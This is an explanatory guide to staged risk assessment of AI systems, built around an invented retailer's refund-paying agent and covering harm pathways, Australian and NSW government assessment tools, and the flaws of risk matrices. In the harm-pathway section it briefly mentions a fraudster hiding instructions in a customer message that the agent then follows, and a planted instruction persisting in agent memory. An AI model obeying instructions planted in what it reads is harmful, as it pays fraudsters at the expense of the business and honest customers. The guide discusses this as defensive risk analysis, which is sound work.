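A staged assessment therefore covers a configured system in one use case, meaning one defined purpose. Srivastava defines a configured system as a model plus its prompts, tools, permissions, data sources, memory, workflow, controls and setting of use. If the retailer raises the payment limit or gives the agent another tool, it has a different configured system built on the same model and may need a new assessment. A supplier's benchmark scores are evidence about the model, but they are weak evidence of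 whether this agent pays the right people.

### The inventory entry

An organisation can only assess the systems it knows about, so it needs an inventory with an entry for each use case. The Digital Transformation Agency's form for Australian government bodies is a reasonable model. It has fields for a name and reference number, a short plain-language description, the type of technology, the pattern of use, and a log of reviews. It also records the officer who carries out the assessment, the owner accountable for the use, and the officer who approves the ratings. Agencies can add other roles, such as the person with authority to switch the system off, so that staff know who this is before an incident.

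The form leaves technical detail to other project documents. An agent's entry should probably include more of it, because "generative AI" describes both the refund agent and a program that summarises its conversations. Listing the model version, the supplier, and each tool with its limits would show readers which configured system the ratings apply to.

### The facts to fix first

Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025), officials answer several questions before they rate inherent risk. They first describe the problem without mentioning AI, then state the purpose of the use, outline alternatives that don't involve AI, and identify everyone the use may affect. The retailer's problem might be that customers wait too long for refunds, and a better screen for the clerks might solve it.

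If the retailer still wants an agent, it has to fix seven facts. As before, the retailer and its figures are invented.

- **Purpose:** to decide refund requests under the written refund policy and pay the valid ones.
- **Authority:** the agent reads messages, looks up orders and pays refunds of up to €200 without approval.
- **Data:** customers' messages, in which anyone can write anything, and order records with names and addresses.
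- **Affected people:** customers who request refunds, staff who handle complaints, and other customers if losses lead to stricter rules.
- **Volume:** 50,000 requests a year.
- **Suppliers:** an outside company provides the language model and can update it.
- **Process replaced:** clerks decided the requests, and a fraud screen checked the payments.

The replaced process is easy to leave out of the description because it is about to disappear. Srivastava measures the loss from an AI failure against a stated baseline. Measured against the clerks, who also paid some false claims, the added loss may be small or even negative. The retailer should measure the clerks' error rate before the switch. It should also find out what the clerks did that no policy document mentions, such as accepting a late return from someone who had been in hospital.

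The retailer can't count on its supplier to have listed the possible harms. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined about 461,000 model cards (developers' descriptions of their models) from the sharing site Hugging Face. Only 14% had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections contained nothing substantive, mostly because the developer hadn't filled in the template. A commercial supplier may do better, but the retailer should read that supplier's documents before relying on them.

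### Three kinds of harm pathway

A harm pathway is a sequence of events from the system's behaviour, or someone's misuse of it, to a harm. Srivastava separates harm from failures, harm from behaviour that works as intended, and harm from misuse, and breaks down the expected loss from each differently. In simplified form:

- failure: chance of a failure × chance that it causes harm despite the controls × average severity
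- intended behaviour: chance of harm × average severity
- misuse: chance of an attempt × chance that it succeeds × average severity

The formula for intended behaviour has no term for failure. If the refund agent followed the policy perfectly, it would cause no loss through failures, but a harsh policy would still hurt customers as much as before. It might hurt more of them, because the agent would never make the exceptions a clerk made. The chance of misuse is hard to estimate from past data because people respond to what works, so one successful false claim will probably lead to more.

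The refund agent has at least four pathways:

| Pathway | Kind | How it happens | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong payment | Failure | The agent matches a message to the wrong order and pays for goods that nobody returned | The retailer |
| Wrongful refusal | Failure | The agent misreads a valid request and refuses it, or never answers | The customer |
| Fraud | Misuse | Someone claims a return that never happened, the agent pays, and others copy the trick | The retailer, and honest customers if it tightens the rules |
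| Hardship | Intended behaviour | A customer in hospital misses the return deadline, and the agent correctly refuses the refund | The customer |

Some events are both misuse and failure, such as when a fraudster hides instructions in a message and the agent follows them. The assessor can list this under fraud, because the fraudster starts it, as long as nobody counts the same loss again as a wrong payment.

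### What a list of failures leaves out

If the retailer listed only failures, its table would omit fraud and hardship. Developers' own lists appear to have a similar gap. Rao and colleagues compared the risks developers list in model cards with those in a large collection of researchers' lists and in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. Malicious use made up 22% of the incidents and 17% of the researchers' risks, but only 4% of the developers'.

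These shares don't measure coverage directly, because developers who mention bias ten times and fraud once still have fraud on their list. The incidents also come from news reports, which are not a random sample of harms. Still, the gap is large, and it is plausible that people who test models every day think first of the model's errors.

Companies also tell investors more about system failures than about harm to outsiders. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the US securities filings of the companies involved. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures but only 2% of social harms, such as damage to the supply of reliable news. For half of all the incidents, the company did not disclose that type of risk before or after the incident.

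The companies may have known about the other risks, since the law requires them to disclose only what matters to investors. But the finding is a reason not to copy pathways from a corporate risk register, which may be selective in the same way. The retailer's register, for example, could easily omit wrongful refusals.

### Starting from published lists

Risk taxonomies, which are published lists of risks sorted into categories, are the easiest place to look for missing pathways. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* presents a database of more than 1,700 risks from 74 lists, sorted into 24 subdomains. According to *The AI risk repository* (2024), which describes an earlier version, the average list covered 8 of the 24 subdomains, and individual lists covered between 1 and 20. An assessor who relies on one list may therefore miss most of the subdomains.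 For a refund agent, 1,700 entries are too many to work through, but the assessor can use the 24 subdomains as a checklist, writing down for each one either a pathway or a reason why none applies.

Security lists are narrower still. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compared a well-known list of security risks in language-model applications with a large set of incidents. More than a third of the incidents, 2,394 in all, fell outside the list's scope, including cases of hiring tools that discriminate. That is reasonable for a list of weaknesses in language models, since the researchers had collected AI harms of every sort. But a retailer that has worked through the list has not yet looked for hardship, which can occur without any security weakness.

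A category such as "discrimination" also doesn't explain which customers would lose their refunds or how. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, criticise most lists for mixing harms with their mechanisms and root causes, so that "dataset bias" appears beside "discriminatory outcomes". Their taxonomy, built for audits, records the mechanisms under each risk and shows an empty slot for any mechanism that has no test. Eticas keeps most of its mechanism lists private, so the retailer would have to write its own, but it can copy the practice of showing which mechanisms lack tests.

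### Learning from past incidents

Incident databases add concrete sequences of events that a team might not imagine. But they contain too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few slow or widely spread harms, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026). A count of incidents also rises with press attention and the number of users, so it can't show how dangerous one kind of system is.

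The second gap is the lack of victims' own accounts. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, found that every report came through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and none came from a child.

The third is technical detail. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public databases lack activity logs, system details and information about tools. In its example, the same self-driving vehicle has two accidents with similar harms, one caused by unexpected braking and the other by a misread stop sign. Sorting by type of harm would group them together, although they need different remedies. For the refund agent, a database will probably supply good examples of fraud but very few of hardship, because a refund correctly refused under a strict policy is unlikely to be reported.

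### Working through the process step by step

In failure mode and effects analysis, a team maps a process and asks how each step could fail. The best measurements of how many failures this method anticipates come from English hospitals, not from AI. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) compared two teams' analyses of antibiotic use with 22 reported incidents. The teams had foreseen the type of failure in 13 of them. Seven of the nine they missed were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021) found that the analysis for a lung radiotherapy service had missed 13 of 38 incidents. Nine of the 13 were delays or problems with appointment times.

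The numbers are small, and staff reported the incidents voluntarily. But both sets of misses suggest that teams think more readily of steps done wrongly than of steps done late or not at all. In the refund table, a request that is never answered therefore counts as a wrongful refusal.

Even careful teams produce different lists. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared two matched groups of five people who analysed the same clinic on the same day, using the same diagram of its work. One group spent six hours on a form of failure mode analysis and found 72 risks. The other spent two hours answering structured "what if" questions and found 61. Less than half of each list appeared in the other. The groups differed as well as the methods, so the study can't show which caused the disagreement, but either way one workshop is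 not enough. A retailer with little time may do better with two short workshops with different people than with one long one.

Another method, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), looks at how the parts of a system control one another. The analyst takes each instruction, such as "pay this refund", and asks what would happen if it were given wrongly, at the wrong time or not at all. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends the method because hazards can arise from interactions around the model as well as inside it. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023) applied both STPA and failure mode analysis to image generators without detailed information about a specific model, so a retailer that buys its model can use them too. It also warns that the findings depend on the initial assumptions, which would include an incomplete description of the agent.

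### Asking the people affected

Customers know how a refused refund affects them, and clerks know which rules they used to make exceptions to. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends involving affected communities and giving the public an accessible way to report harms.

Consultation can also miss some risks. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, surveyed 960 people in the United States about scenarios with an imaginary chatbot. Participants widely recognised failures visible in the output, such as invented facts, but were often unaware of problems in design and release, such as how developers collect data. Customers may likewise notice a rude refusal without knowing that a supplier's update caused it. The retailer should therefore ask them about consequences and look elsewhere for technical causes. It also needs to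 include customers whose requests the clerks refused, since a survey sent after successful refunds would miss them.

### Checking the description against the pathways

The assessor can then use the list to test the description by noting where each component appears. The order records and the payment tool appear under wrong payment, and the refund policy appears under hardship. The supplier's model appears nowhere in the table, but the supplier could update it overnight, and the agent could start refusing claims it would have paid the day before. The assessor should add model updates as a cause of wrongful refusals, which doesn't require a fifth pathway. Otherwise, nobody may think to test the agent after an update.

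The table lists the order look-up only as a source of payment errors, although it also gives the agent access to names and addresses. Srivastava's worked example, another invented refund agent, has a separate pathway for revealing one customer's data to another. It is the only pathway rated high-consequence, because nobody can undo the disclosure. The retailer may cover this risk in its data protection assessment, but it should record that in the agent's file to show that the gap in the table is deliberate.

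A tool that appears in no pathway is a stronger sign of trouble. Suppose the supplier switched on a tool for changing delivery addresses by default, and staff discover months later that the agent can use it. If the agent doesn't need the tool, the retailer should remove it. If it does, the list of pathways is missing one in which someone takes over an account and redirects a parcel. Either way, the retailer rated the system's risk without accounting for a tool the agent had.

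Complaints can reveal events that involve something nobody described. If a customer writes that "the clerk always used to let me send things back late", the description of the old process left out an exception, and the assessor should ask the remaining clerks what other exceptions they made.

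## Rating inherent risk

The retailer has a description of its refund agent and a list of four harm pathways, but it still needs definitions of "low", "medium" and "high". The Australian Government's tool provides them. Although the tool is written for public bodies, a company can use its method.

Australian agencies have until 15 December 2026 to start assessing the AI uses covered by government policy, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI impact assessment tool*. The policy covers a use if, for example, the public may deal with the AI without human review, or if the AI uses personal data. A government version of the refund agent would meet both criteria.

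### The Australian tool step by step

The assessing officer rates the use in eight categories:

- access to government services
- unfair discrimination
- stereotyping or demeaning portrayals
- harm to people, organisations or the environment
- privacy
- security risks that come from sensitive data
- security risks that come from how the system works or who supplied it
- damage to reputation or public confidence

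In each category, the officer chooses a likelihood and a consequence. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk consequence rating advice*, written for a 2024 pilot of the tool, gives a percentage range for each of the five likelihood levels. "Rare" means less than 5%, "unlikely" 5–30%, "possible" 31–60%, "likely" 61–90%, and "almost certain" 91% or more.

The five consequence levels run from insignificant to severe, and each has a description in every category. For harm to people and organisations, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix* describes a minor consequence as isolated incidents that mildly affect the public, or manageable costs for businesses. A moderate consequence has noticeable negative effects on the public, or causes losses that make businesses less competitive. A major one causes significant public harm and possibly lasting damage. None of these descriptions includes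 a number, so the officer has to decide how many people a harm must affect to be "noticeable".

The officer then looks up the rating in a risk matrix. For each likelihood, the table shows which consequences lead to which rating in the pilot version, from the Digital Transformation Agency's *3. Threshold assessment*:

| Likelihood | Rated low | Rated medium | Rated high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | None | Insignificant, minor | Moderate, major, severe |
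| Likely | None | Insignificant, minor, moderate | Major, severe |
| Possible | Insignificant | Minor, moderate | Major, severe |
| Unlikely | Insignificant, minor | Moderate, major | Severe |
| Rare | Insignificant, minor, moderate | Major, severe | None |

Agencies should take the likelihood scale and the matrix from the current form, in case either has changed since the pilot.

The officer also writes a short reason for each rating, covering the main factors, assumptions and evidence. For wrongful refusals, the retailer might write that it expects about 500 a year, that the estimate comes from a test on past requests, and that nobody reviews the agent's refusals. A reviewer can check each of those statements, unlike a vague reason such as "Medium, because AI sometimes makes mistakes".

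If the officer is unsure, or colleagues disagree, the Digital Transformation Agency tells the officer to choose the higher rating. This sends the uses that people understand least to a fuller assessment. A "high" rating may therefore reflect uncertainty as much as danger, so the written reason should make clear which.

Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *3. Inherent risk assessment*, the overall rating is the highest rating in any category. Averaging the ratings instead could hide a serious privacy risk among seven harmless categories. The drawback of the rule is that a use with one medium rating gets the same overall rating as a use with eight medium ratings.

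### The gate after the rating

If every category is low, the officer may recommend ending the assessment. An approving officer reviews the analysis and decides whether to agree. If any category is medium or high, the Digital Transformation Agency's *4. Threshold assessment outcome* gives three options: complete a full assessment, change the scope or function of the use until every rating is low, or abandon the use. The retailer could narrow its use by having the agent only tell customers the status of their refund, without deciding on refunds or paying them.

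If the overall rating is high, the agency must have a governance body oversee the use and, under the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA)'s *Standard for accountability*, must notify the DTA if it decides to deploy.

The Digital Transformation Agency's pilot guidance, *3. Threshold assessment*, gave officers another way to reach a low rating by letting them amend the "scope, function or risk controls". A team could therefore write that staff would monitor the system, lower the rating to "low", and skip the full assessment in which someone would have examined the monitoring. The current guidance no longer mentions controls at this step.

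### What the pilot found

Twenty-one agencies volunteered for the pilot, which ran from September to November 2024. They reported assessing 43 uses of AI, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Context, data and rationale*. Of these assessments, 22 ended at the initial stage with low ratings and 14 went further, though none completed every section. The agencies did not specify how far the other seven went. Only two of the 43 uses were rated high.

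Sixteen agencies returned 23 survey responses. About two-thirds of respondents said the tool identified risks that existing processes would have missed, and 41% of those who answered the question said they changed their project as a result. But 43% named the risk rating as a particular difficulty. Officers in the pilot had been told to rate risks after taking any safeguards into account, so they had to judge the danger and the quality of the safeguards at the same time. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Findings and recommendations* acknowledged that this made subjective or inconsistent ratings more likely, and recommended focusing on inherent risk.

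The pilot is better evidence of whether officials can use the form than of whether their ratings are right. Most of the uses were simple and at an early stage, and the survey covered the process, not the accuracy of the results. The agency suggests that officers unfamiliar with AI may have rated some uses "low" that should have gone on to the longer assessment. The approving officer is the main protection against that mistake, but may know no more about AI than the assessing officer. The pilot also tested the old rule for counting safeguards, so it can't show whether inherent ratings are more consistent.

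### The refund agent in numbers

An assessor with some data can estimate inherent risk without a matrix:

expected yearly loss = uses per year × probability of failure per use × average severity

If the retailer counts only customer login and the €200 limit as controls, suppose 2% of the 50,000 requests lead to a wrong payment and the average wrong payment is €80. The agent then makes 1,000 wrong payments a year, and the inherent loss is 1,000 × €80, or €80,000.

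With a figure in euros, the retailer can compare the risk with the price of reducing it, which a rating of "medium" doesn't allow. For example, a review team at €200,000 a year would cost more than all the wrong payments it could prevent.

Suppose also that the agent wrongly refuses 1% of requests. That harms 500 customers a year, but the €80,000 doesn't include this harm, because the retailer keeps their money. The retailer could add up the refunds it withheld, but the total would omit the hours customers spend complaining and the effect on someone who needed the money for rent. Putting a price on those things requires a value judgment, which would be hard to see in a single total. It is better to report the €80,000 in wrong payments and the 500 wrongly refused customers separately.

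### Placing both harms in the matrix

The retailer's 2% could go in the bottom or the top row of the matrix. A 2% chance of a wrong payment on a single request is "rare", but over a year of 50,000 requests, at least one wrong payment is practically certain. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, identify the same ambiguity in the Act's definition of risk, since a probability means little unless the event is specified.

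This choice can determine the outcome at the gate. An assessor who measures likelihood per request can't rate even a severe harm above "medium" when it happens in 2% of cases, because the "rare" row contains no "high". If the assessor measures likelihood per year instead, a busy system will usually fall in the "almost certain" row, which contains no "low", so it can hardly ever pass. Even if the agent made only one error in 10,000 requests, the retailer could expect about five errors a year, and the chance of at least one would be over 99%.

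The Australian scale describes risks that may occur "within the foreseeable future", which fits a period of time better than a single request. The retailer should therefore rate both likelihood and consequence over a year of use. If it combined the chance of a wrong payment on a single request with a whole year's losses, it could rate the likelihood "rare" and the consequence "moderate", which gives a "low" risk.

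If the estimate is sound, a loss of around €80,000 a year from wrong payments is almost certain. A retailer that handles 50,000 refunds a year can probably absorb that loss, so the consequence is minor and the rating is medium. For a small firm that would have to raise its prices, the consequence might be moderate and the rating high.

Wrongful refusals affect 500 customers a year, too many to count as isolated incidents, so the consequence is moderate and the rating is high. A colleague could reasonably call the consequence minor and the rating medium, because most of these customers lose less than €200 and can complain. Under the Australian rule, the higher rating applies when assessors disagree like this.

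Both harms belong to the same category. The wrongful refusals make that category's rating high, and therefore the overall rating too, even though they add nothing to the loss in euros. An agency following the Australian definition exactly might rate wrong payments lower, because it would assume that an existing fraud screen works.

### How a matrix can rank risks the wrong way round

The UK Government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) asks teams to score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two scores. Because it also attaches probabilities and sums of money to the levels, it is possible to check the results against expected losses. The two risks here are invented, but the scores follow the toolkit's levels:

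| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 85% | 19% |
| Loss if it happens | £12,000 | £900,000 |
| Likelihood score | 5 | 2 |
| Impact score | 2 | 4 |
| Risk score | 10 | 8 |
| Expected loss | £10,200 | £171,000 |

Risk A gets the higher score, although the expected loss from risk B is nearly 17 times as large, so a team that dealt with its highest scores first would start with the wrong risk.

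The main cause is that the scores rise in equal steps but the losses they represent do not. An impact score of 4 is twice a score of 2, but it represents losses of £200,000 to £1 million, compared with £10,000 to £50,000 for a score of 2. Each level also covers a wide range, so a 19% chance gets the same likelihood score as a 6% chance, and a loss of £900,000 gets the same impact score as one of £210,000.

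Cox (2008) analysed these problems mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, in some cases less than 10%. A matrix can also give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, and a higher rating to the smaller of two risks. Cox also objected that rating an uncertain consequence requires subjective judgment, so two people may give opposite ratings to the same risk.

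The most serious errors arise when frequent harms tend to be mild and severe harms tend to be rare. Suppose frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1, count as high above 0.5, and always add up to 0.75. A risk with a severity of 0.4 and a frequency of 0.35 is low on both scales, so a simple matrix rates it "low". A risk with a severity of 0.1 and a frequency of 0.65 is high on one scale, so the matrix rates it "medium". But multiplying severity by frequency gives 0.14 for the "low" risk and 0.065 for the "medium" one. Cox concluded that a matrix can be "worse than useless" for risks that follow this pattern, because choosing at random would produce better decisions.

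The pattern is common because organisations usually work hardest to prevent their most serious harms. The refund agent fits it too, with many small payment errors and perhaps an occasional large fraud.

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, checked Cox's argument against Canadian data on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit. The more severe infections were indeed much rarer. The largest risk that the matrix rated "low" was about 1,000 times the smallest, which supports Cox's point about range. But the real risks rated "medium" were still larger than those rated "low", and they got a wrong ranking only after adding invented data points that followed the trend in the real ones. The severity values were also their own judgments, so the test is limited, but it suggests that the worst case may not occur often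 in practice.

People also misread matrices that contain no ranking errors. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised online experiments with 2,699 members of the British public. In the first, people who saw a standard matrix correctly answered an average of 7.6 out of 18 questions comparing risks, not significantly better than people who read a short text. Each level in these matrices stood for a fivefold increase. In the second experiment, labelling the levels 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5 raised the average score from 7.6 to 10.4.

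The same change would correct the ranking of the two British risks. If the impact levels had those labels, risk A would score 25 (5 × 5) and risk B would score 250 (2 × 125). The labels suit the toolkit's levels of financial loss, which rise four- or fivefold at each step, but they would not suit the Australian consequence levels, because nobody has established that a "major" loss of public confidence is five times as bad as a "moderate" one.

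### When a matrix is good enough

Critics disagree about whether to keep risk matrices. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists 24 problems and recommends replacing them with fully quantitative methods. Vatanpour and colleagues would keep matrices because discussing where a risk belongs makes staff think about what could go wrong, but they warn against treating the result as the decision. New South Wales has moved away from likelihood and impact ratings in its framework for government AI.

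Krisper's advice is sound where data exist. The retailer can count wrong payments, so it has little reason to replace €80,000 with "medium". But an agency planning its first chatbot may have no failure data at all, and rating failure as "unlikely" would be better than making up a probability of 3.7%.

A matrix is also good enough when little depends on the exact order of the risks. The Australian gate only has to separate clearly harmless uses from the rest. Rating a harmless use "medium" creates some extra paperwork for the agency, but a false "low" is dangerous because it ends the assessment. Approving officers should therefore spend most of their time on low ratings near the edge of a category, such as a moderate harm with an estimated likelihood of 4%.

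A matrix is a poor basis for dividing a safety budget or choosing between two controls. An assessor also can't add ratings together, because no number of "low" ratings equals a "medium". The retailer needs estimates in euros or in numbers of people harmed for these tasks.

### Using ranges instead of single figures

The €80,000 figure is uncertain because it depends on an estimated error rate. Suppose the 2% came from testing the agent on 200 past requests, of which four led to a wrong payment. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate then runs from about 0.5% to 5%, which corresponds to an expected loss of roughly €20,000 to €200,000 a year. If the retailer tested 2,000 requests and found 40 wrong payments, the interval would narrow to about 1.4% to 2.7%, or €56,000 to €108,000.

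Both ranges assume that next year's requests will resemble the tested ones. That may stop being true once fraudsters discover what the agent accepts.

The average also doesn't show how quickly losses occur. A thousand errors of €80 spread over a year cost €80,000, and so do 400 false claims of €200 that a fraud ring submits in one weekend. Staff would have months to notice and correct the cause of the small errors, but only hours to stop the ring. The retailer should therefore estimate the average loss, the loss in a bad year and the fastest loss it could suffer.

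### Asking experts for estimates

The UK toolkit suggests estimating likelihood from past data, tests of the model, expert judgment, and experiments during early releases. The retailer can get error rates from tests, but it has no data on how fraudsters will respond to a new agent, so it has to rely on expert judgment for that.

Expert elicitation is a structured way to do this. In a common version, each expert separately gives a low, a central and a high estimate, with reasons. The organiser shows everyone the anonymous answers, the experts revise their own, and the organiser combines the results. The experts first estimate separately because people who estimate together tend to follow whoever speaks first. The retailer might ask a fraud investigator, a former refund clerk and an engineer who knows the agent.

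Researchers have recently used similar methods for AI risks on a much larger scale. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recruited 272 experts for a Delphi study, in which participants answer the same questions over several rounds, and 214 completed all three rounds. For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was in the next five years. They did this for two scenarios, one of which assumed that governments and organisations would take practical, cost-effective steps to reduce the risks.

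An estimate for that scenario already accounts for some safeguards, so an assessor should not record it as an inherent rating. The study also selected participants for their experience or research in AI governance and risk, which doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts. But the answer format would improve an ordinary risk form. An officer who puts 60 points on "minor", 35 on "moderate" and 5 on "major" records uncertainty that a single choice of "minor" would leave out.

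*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) also explores using a language model to simulate the experts. The model takes on several expert profiles in turn. For each, it analyses the scenario, checks its first estimate for over- or underconfidence, and gives a probability with reasons. The final estimate is the simple average of these probabilities.

They designed four tests of the method:

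1. whether the estimates follow the difficulty of tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges
2. whether the estimated help that AI gives an attacker increases with the difficulty of the benchmark tasks
3. whether the estimates move in the right direction when the attacker or the defences become stronger
4. how the trends compare with those from groups of human experts

These checks are sensible, but a model could pass them and still get every probability of harm wrong by a factor of ten. The Cybench test concerns the difficulty of tasks, not how often attacks cause damage, and the human experts in the last test could share the model's mistakes. A simple average can also hide disagreement, so if one profile estimates 1% and another 9%, the assessor should report both figures and find out why they differ before using 5%.

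For the refund agent, a simulated panel could provide inexpensive first estimates of fraud and suggest reasons the team had missed. It would be a poor substitute for the clerks' records of actual errors.

### Signs of a bad rating

A reviewer can often tell from the written reason for an inherent rating that the assessor has counted a control that belongs in a later stage. Rating the risk "low" because "staff will check unusual refunds" is one example. The reviewer can cross out every safeguard that isn't on the agreed list of assumptions and see whether the remaining reasons still support the rating. For the refund agent, only customer login and the €200 limit should be left.

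Some assessors avoid the ends of a scale, which can produce a rating of "medium" in every category. A review of risk matrices in JPT, a petroleum industry magazine, lists this "centering bias" among their known deficiencies. According to eight2late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009), the consultant Douglas Hubbard found that 75% of answers on five-point scales were 3 or 4. The habit is easy to miss in the pilot version of the Australian matrix, because an officer who uses only the middle three levels of each scale gets "medium" for six of the nine combinations.

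A system can deserve eight medium ratings, but each rating should have its own explanation. The refund agent's risk of wrongly refusing customers has little in common with its risk of demeaning a social group, so near-identical reasons for the ratings suggest that nobody considered the categories separately. The reviewer could ask the assessor which of the eight risks is the most serious and what evidence would raise or lower its rating.

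An organisation that rates a system's risk after signing a contract with the supplier has a strong reason to find the risk low. Gasiola and colleagues use the term "risk hacking" for manipulating a risk assessment to get a system into a lower class, and warn that it could happen if companies choose their own methods under the EU AI Act. For the refund agent, the retailer could easily move wrong payments from medium to low by measuring likelihood per request instead of per year, without altering the agent.

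Reviewers should compare the date of the rating with the dates of the contract and the launch announcement, and read any earlier drafts. If the rating fell shortly before launch, the change needs an explanation based on new evidence or a real change in the use. Reviewers should also check who approved the rating. The Australian tool allows the person accountable for a use to serve as its assessing or approving officer, so the owner of a delayed project could decide whether it can skip the full assessment. The retailer could avoid this by having someone outside the refund project approve the rating before it signs the contract.

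## Assessing system attributes

The refund agent's inherent rating is high because the agent would wrongly refuse about 500 customers a year. In the second stage, the assessor examines the agent's features, called system attributes, and works out how each one affects the harm pathways. The retailer needs this stage because it can't tell from the rating alone which features make the harm more likely or more serious, or which of them it could change.

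### How attributes change risk

Autonomy, which is how much a system does without a person's involvement, is easy to confuse with authority, which is the range of actions open to it. An agent that works alone and can only read order records may mislead staff, but it can't spend money. An agent with a payment tool can make a mistaken payment unless a clerk has to approve each one and catches the mistake.

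Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, grade autonomy on a five-level scale that other researchers developed. The name of each level is the role that remains for the user:

1. Operator: the user directs every action.
2. Collaborator: the user and the agent plan and act together.
3. Consultant: the agent leads, but consults the user about preferences or expertise.
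4. Approver: the agent turns to the user only in specified risky situations.
5. Observer: the user can only watch.

If staff approve refunds above €200, the refund agent is at level 4 for payments. But nobody reviews its refusals, so it is at level 5 for those. Under Liu and colleagues' rules, level 4 points to a medium rating, while level 5 makes the whole system high-risk. The assessor should therefore record a separate level for each kind of action. A single level would also hide that the agent has more freedom to refuse refunds than to approve them.

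Reach is the set of other systems that a system can affect. The refund agent reads order records and triggers payments, so a mistake in the records can lead to a loss of money. Sensitive data makes a leak more serious, but a leak also requires an outgoing channel, which this agent has because it writes to customers. Memory lets a mistake or a planted instruction persist beyond a single conversation. If the agent kept notes on its customers, a false note that a customer always returns goods could cause incorrect payments for months.

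Reversibility is whether the organisation can undo an action, and redress is whether the affected person can get it corrected. The retailer can reverse a wrongful refusal by paying, but nobody can reverse the disclosure of a home address. A customer who was wrongly refused still has no redress if they can't reach anyone with the power to approve the payment.

Scale is how many people a system affects and how quickly. The agent handles nearly 1,000 requests a week, so if an update makes it misread a common type of receipt, hundreds of customers may lose their refunds before staff notice a pattern in the complaints. Opacity adds to risk indirectly, by delaying the discovery of damage. If the agent refuses a refund without giving a reason, neither the customer nor a clerk can tell whether it misread the receipt or applied the deadline correctly.

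### The New South Wales framework

New South Wales government agencies assess their uses of AI with a 16-question workbook that calculates a risk rating from their answers. Under the previous framework, agencies judged the level of risk themselves. Daniel Ward of the state's Office for AI told Digital NSW, the government's digital arm, that the new method had to be less subjective.

CSIRO, which helped to develop the scoring, describes three intrinsic dimensions and seven design dimensions. The intrinsic ones, which would apply even if a person did the task, are purpose and domain, irreversibility of harm, and the affected population and its vulnerability. The design dimensions are:

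- autonomy and human override
- data sensitivity and processing
- redress and correctability
- lifecycle maturity
- control and transparency
- security and operational context
- decision directness

The framework combines the answers in four layers of logic:

1. Intrinsic rules rate a use high by default if it inherently involves health, safety or fundamental rights, or if its harms could be irreversible.
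2. Pattern matching finds dangerous combinations, such as sensitive data without any means of redress.
3. A safety net catches high risks that the other rules may have missed and picks out new risky patterns in the design.
4. A cumulative score gives a risk level, which the framework compares with the results of the earlier layers. A mismatch marks an unusual case.

CSIRO uses several layers because each kind of logic has a different weakness. Fixed rules are consistent but can miss context, while scores become unreliable if the designers set the thresholds badly.

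If a state agency used the refund agent to return overpaid fees, the agent's intrinsic risk would probably still be low, but pattern matching might rate it high. CSIRO gives autonomy, external hosting and a lack of human oversight as an example of factors that together raise the risk. The agent fits this example because it pays without approval, uses an outside company's model and has nobody reviewing its refusals.

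The NSW Government's *NSW strengthens AI oversight with modernised framework* classes a public chatbot that helps people apply for services as high-risk because it could collect sensitive personal information and influence the advice people receive. An agent that decides cases as well as discussing them would probably rate at least as high.

The tool supplements the 16 questions with follow-up questions that fit the use, selected from a set of 349. The framework also lists 32 critical uses, such as health diagnosis.

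### Why it doesn't ask which safeguards exist

An agency using CSIRO's framework answers questions about the conditions that create or amplify risk, and the framework then supplies suitable treatments and policy requirements. CSIRO avoided questions such as "Have you used X safeguard?" to manage complexity and keep the framework adaptable. A list of safeguards would need constant revision as the technology changed.

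This choice also suits a staged assessment because the answers don't depend on untested safeguards. The agent's ability to pay without approval still matters even if the fraud screen turns out to be useless.

The separation isn't complete, because human override and redress are also safeguards. An agency that reports a working override may get a lower design risk rating before anyone has checked whether staff ever use it.

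The word "intrinsic" also has two meanings in official descriptions of the framework. CSIRO treats autonomy as a design risk, but Ward says in the interview with Digital NSW that the 16 questions identify intrinsic risk before mitigations and that they cover the level of autonomy. An agency that reports an "intrinsic" rating to another body should therefore say whether the rating includes the system's design.

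### The time saved and the validation

Ward said the old assessment took more than 40 hours and the new one takes 15 minutes. The NSW Government says the time fell from days to less than 30 minutes. Both figures come from the government that introduced the tool, and neither comes with measurements of how long agencies took.

They also cover only the initial assessment. A high-risk chatbot still needs a privacy impact assessment, security and legal reviews, and accessibility checks. Most of the saving therefore probably goes to low-risk uses, as it should, provided that the short assessment identifies them correctly.

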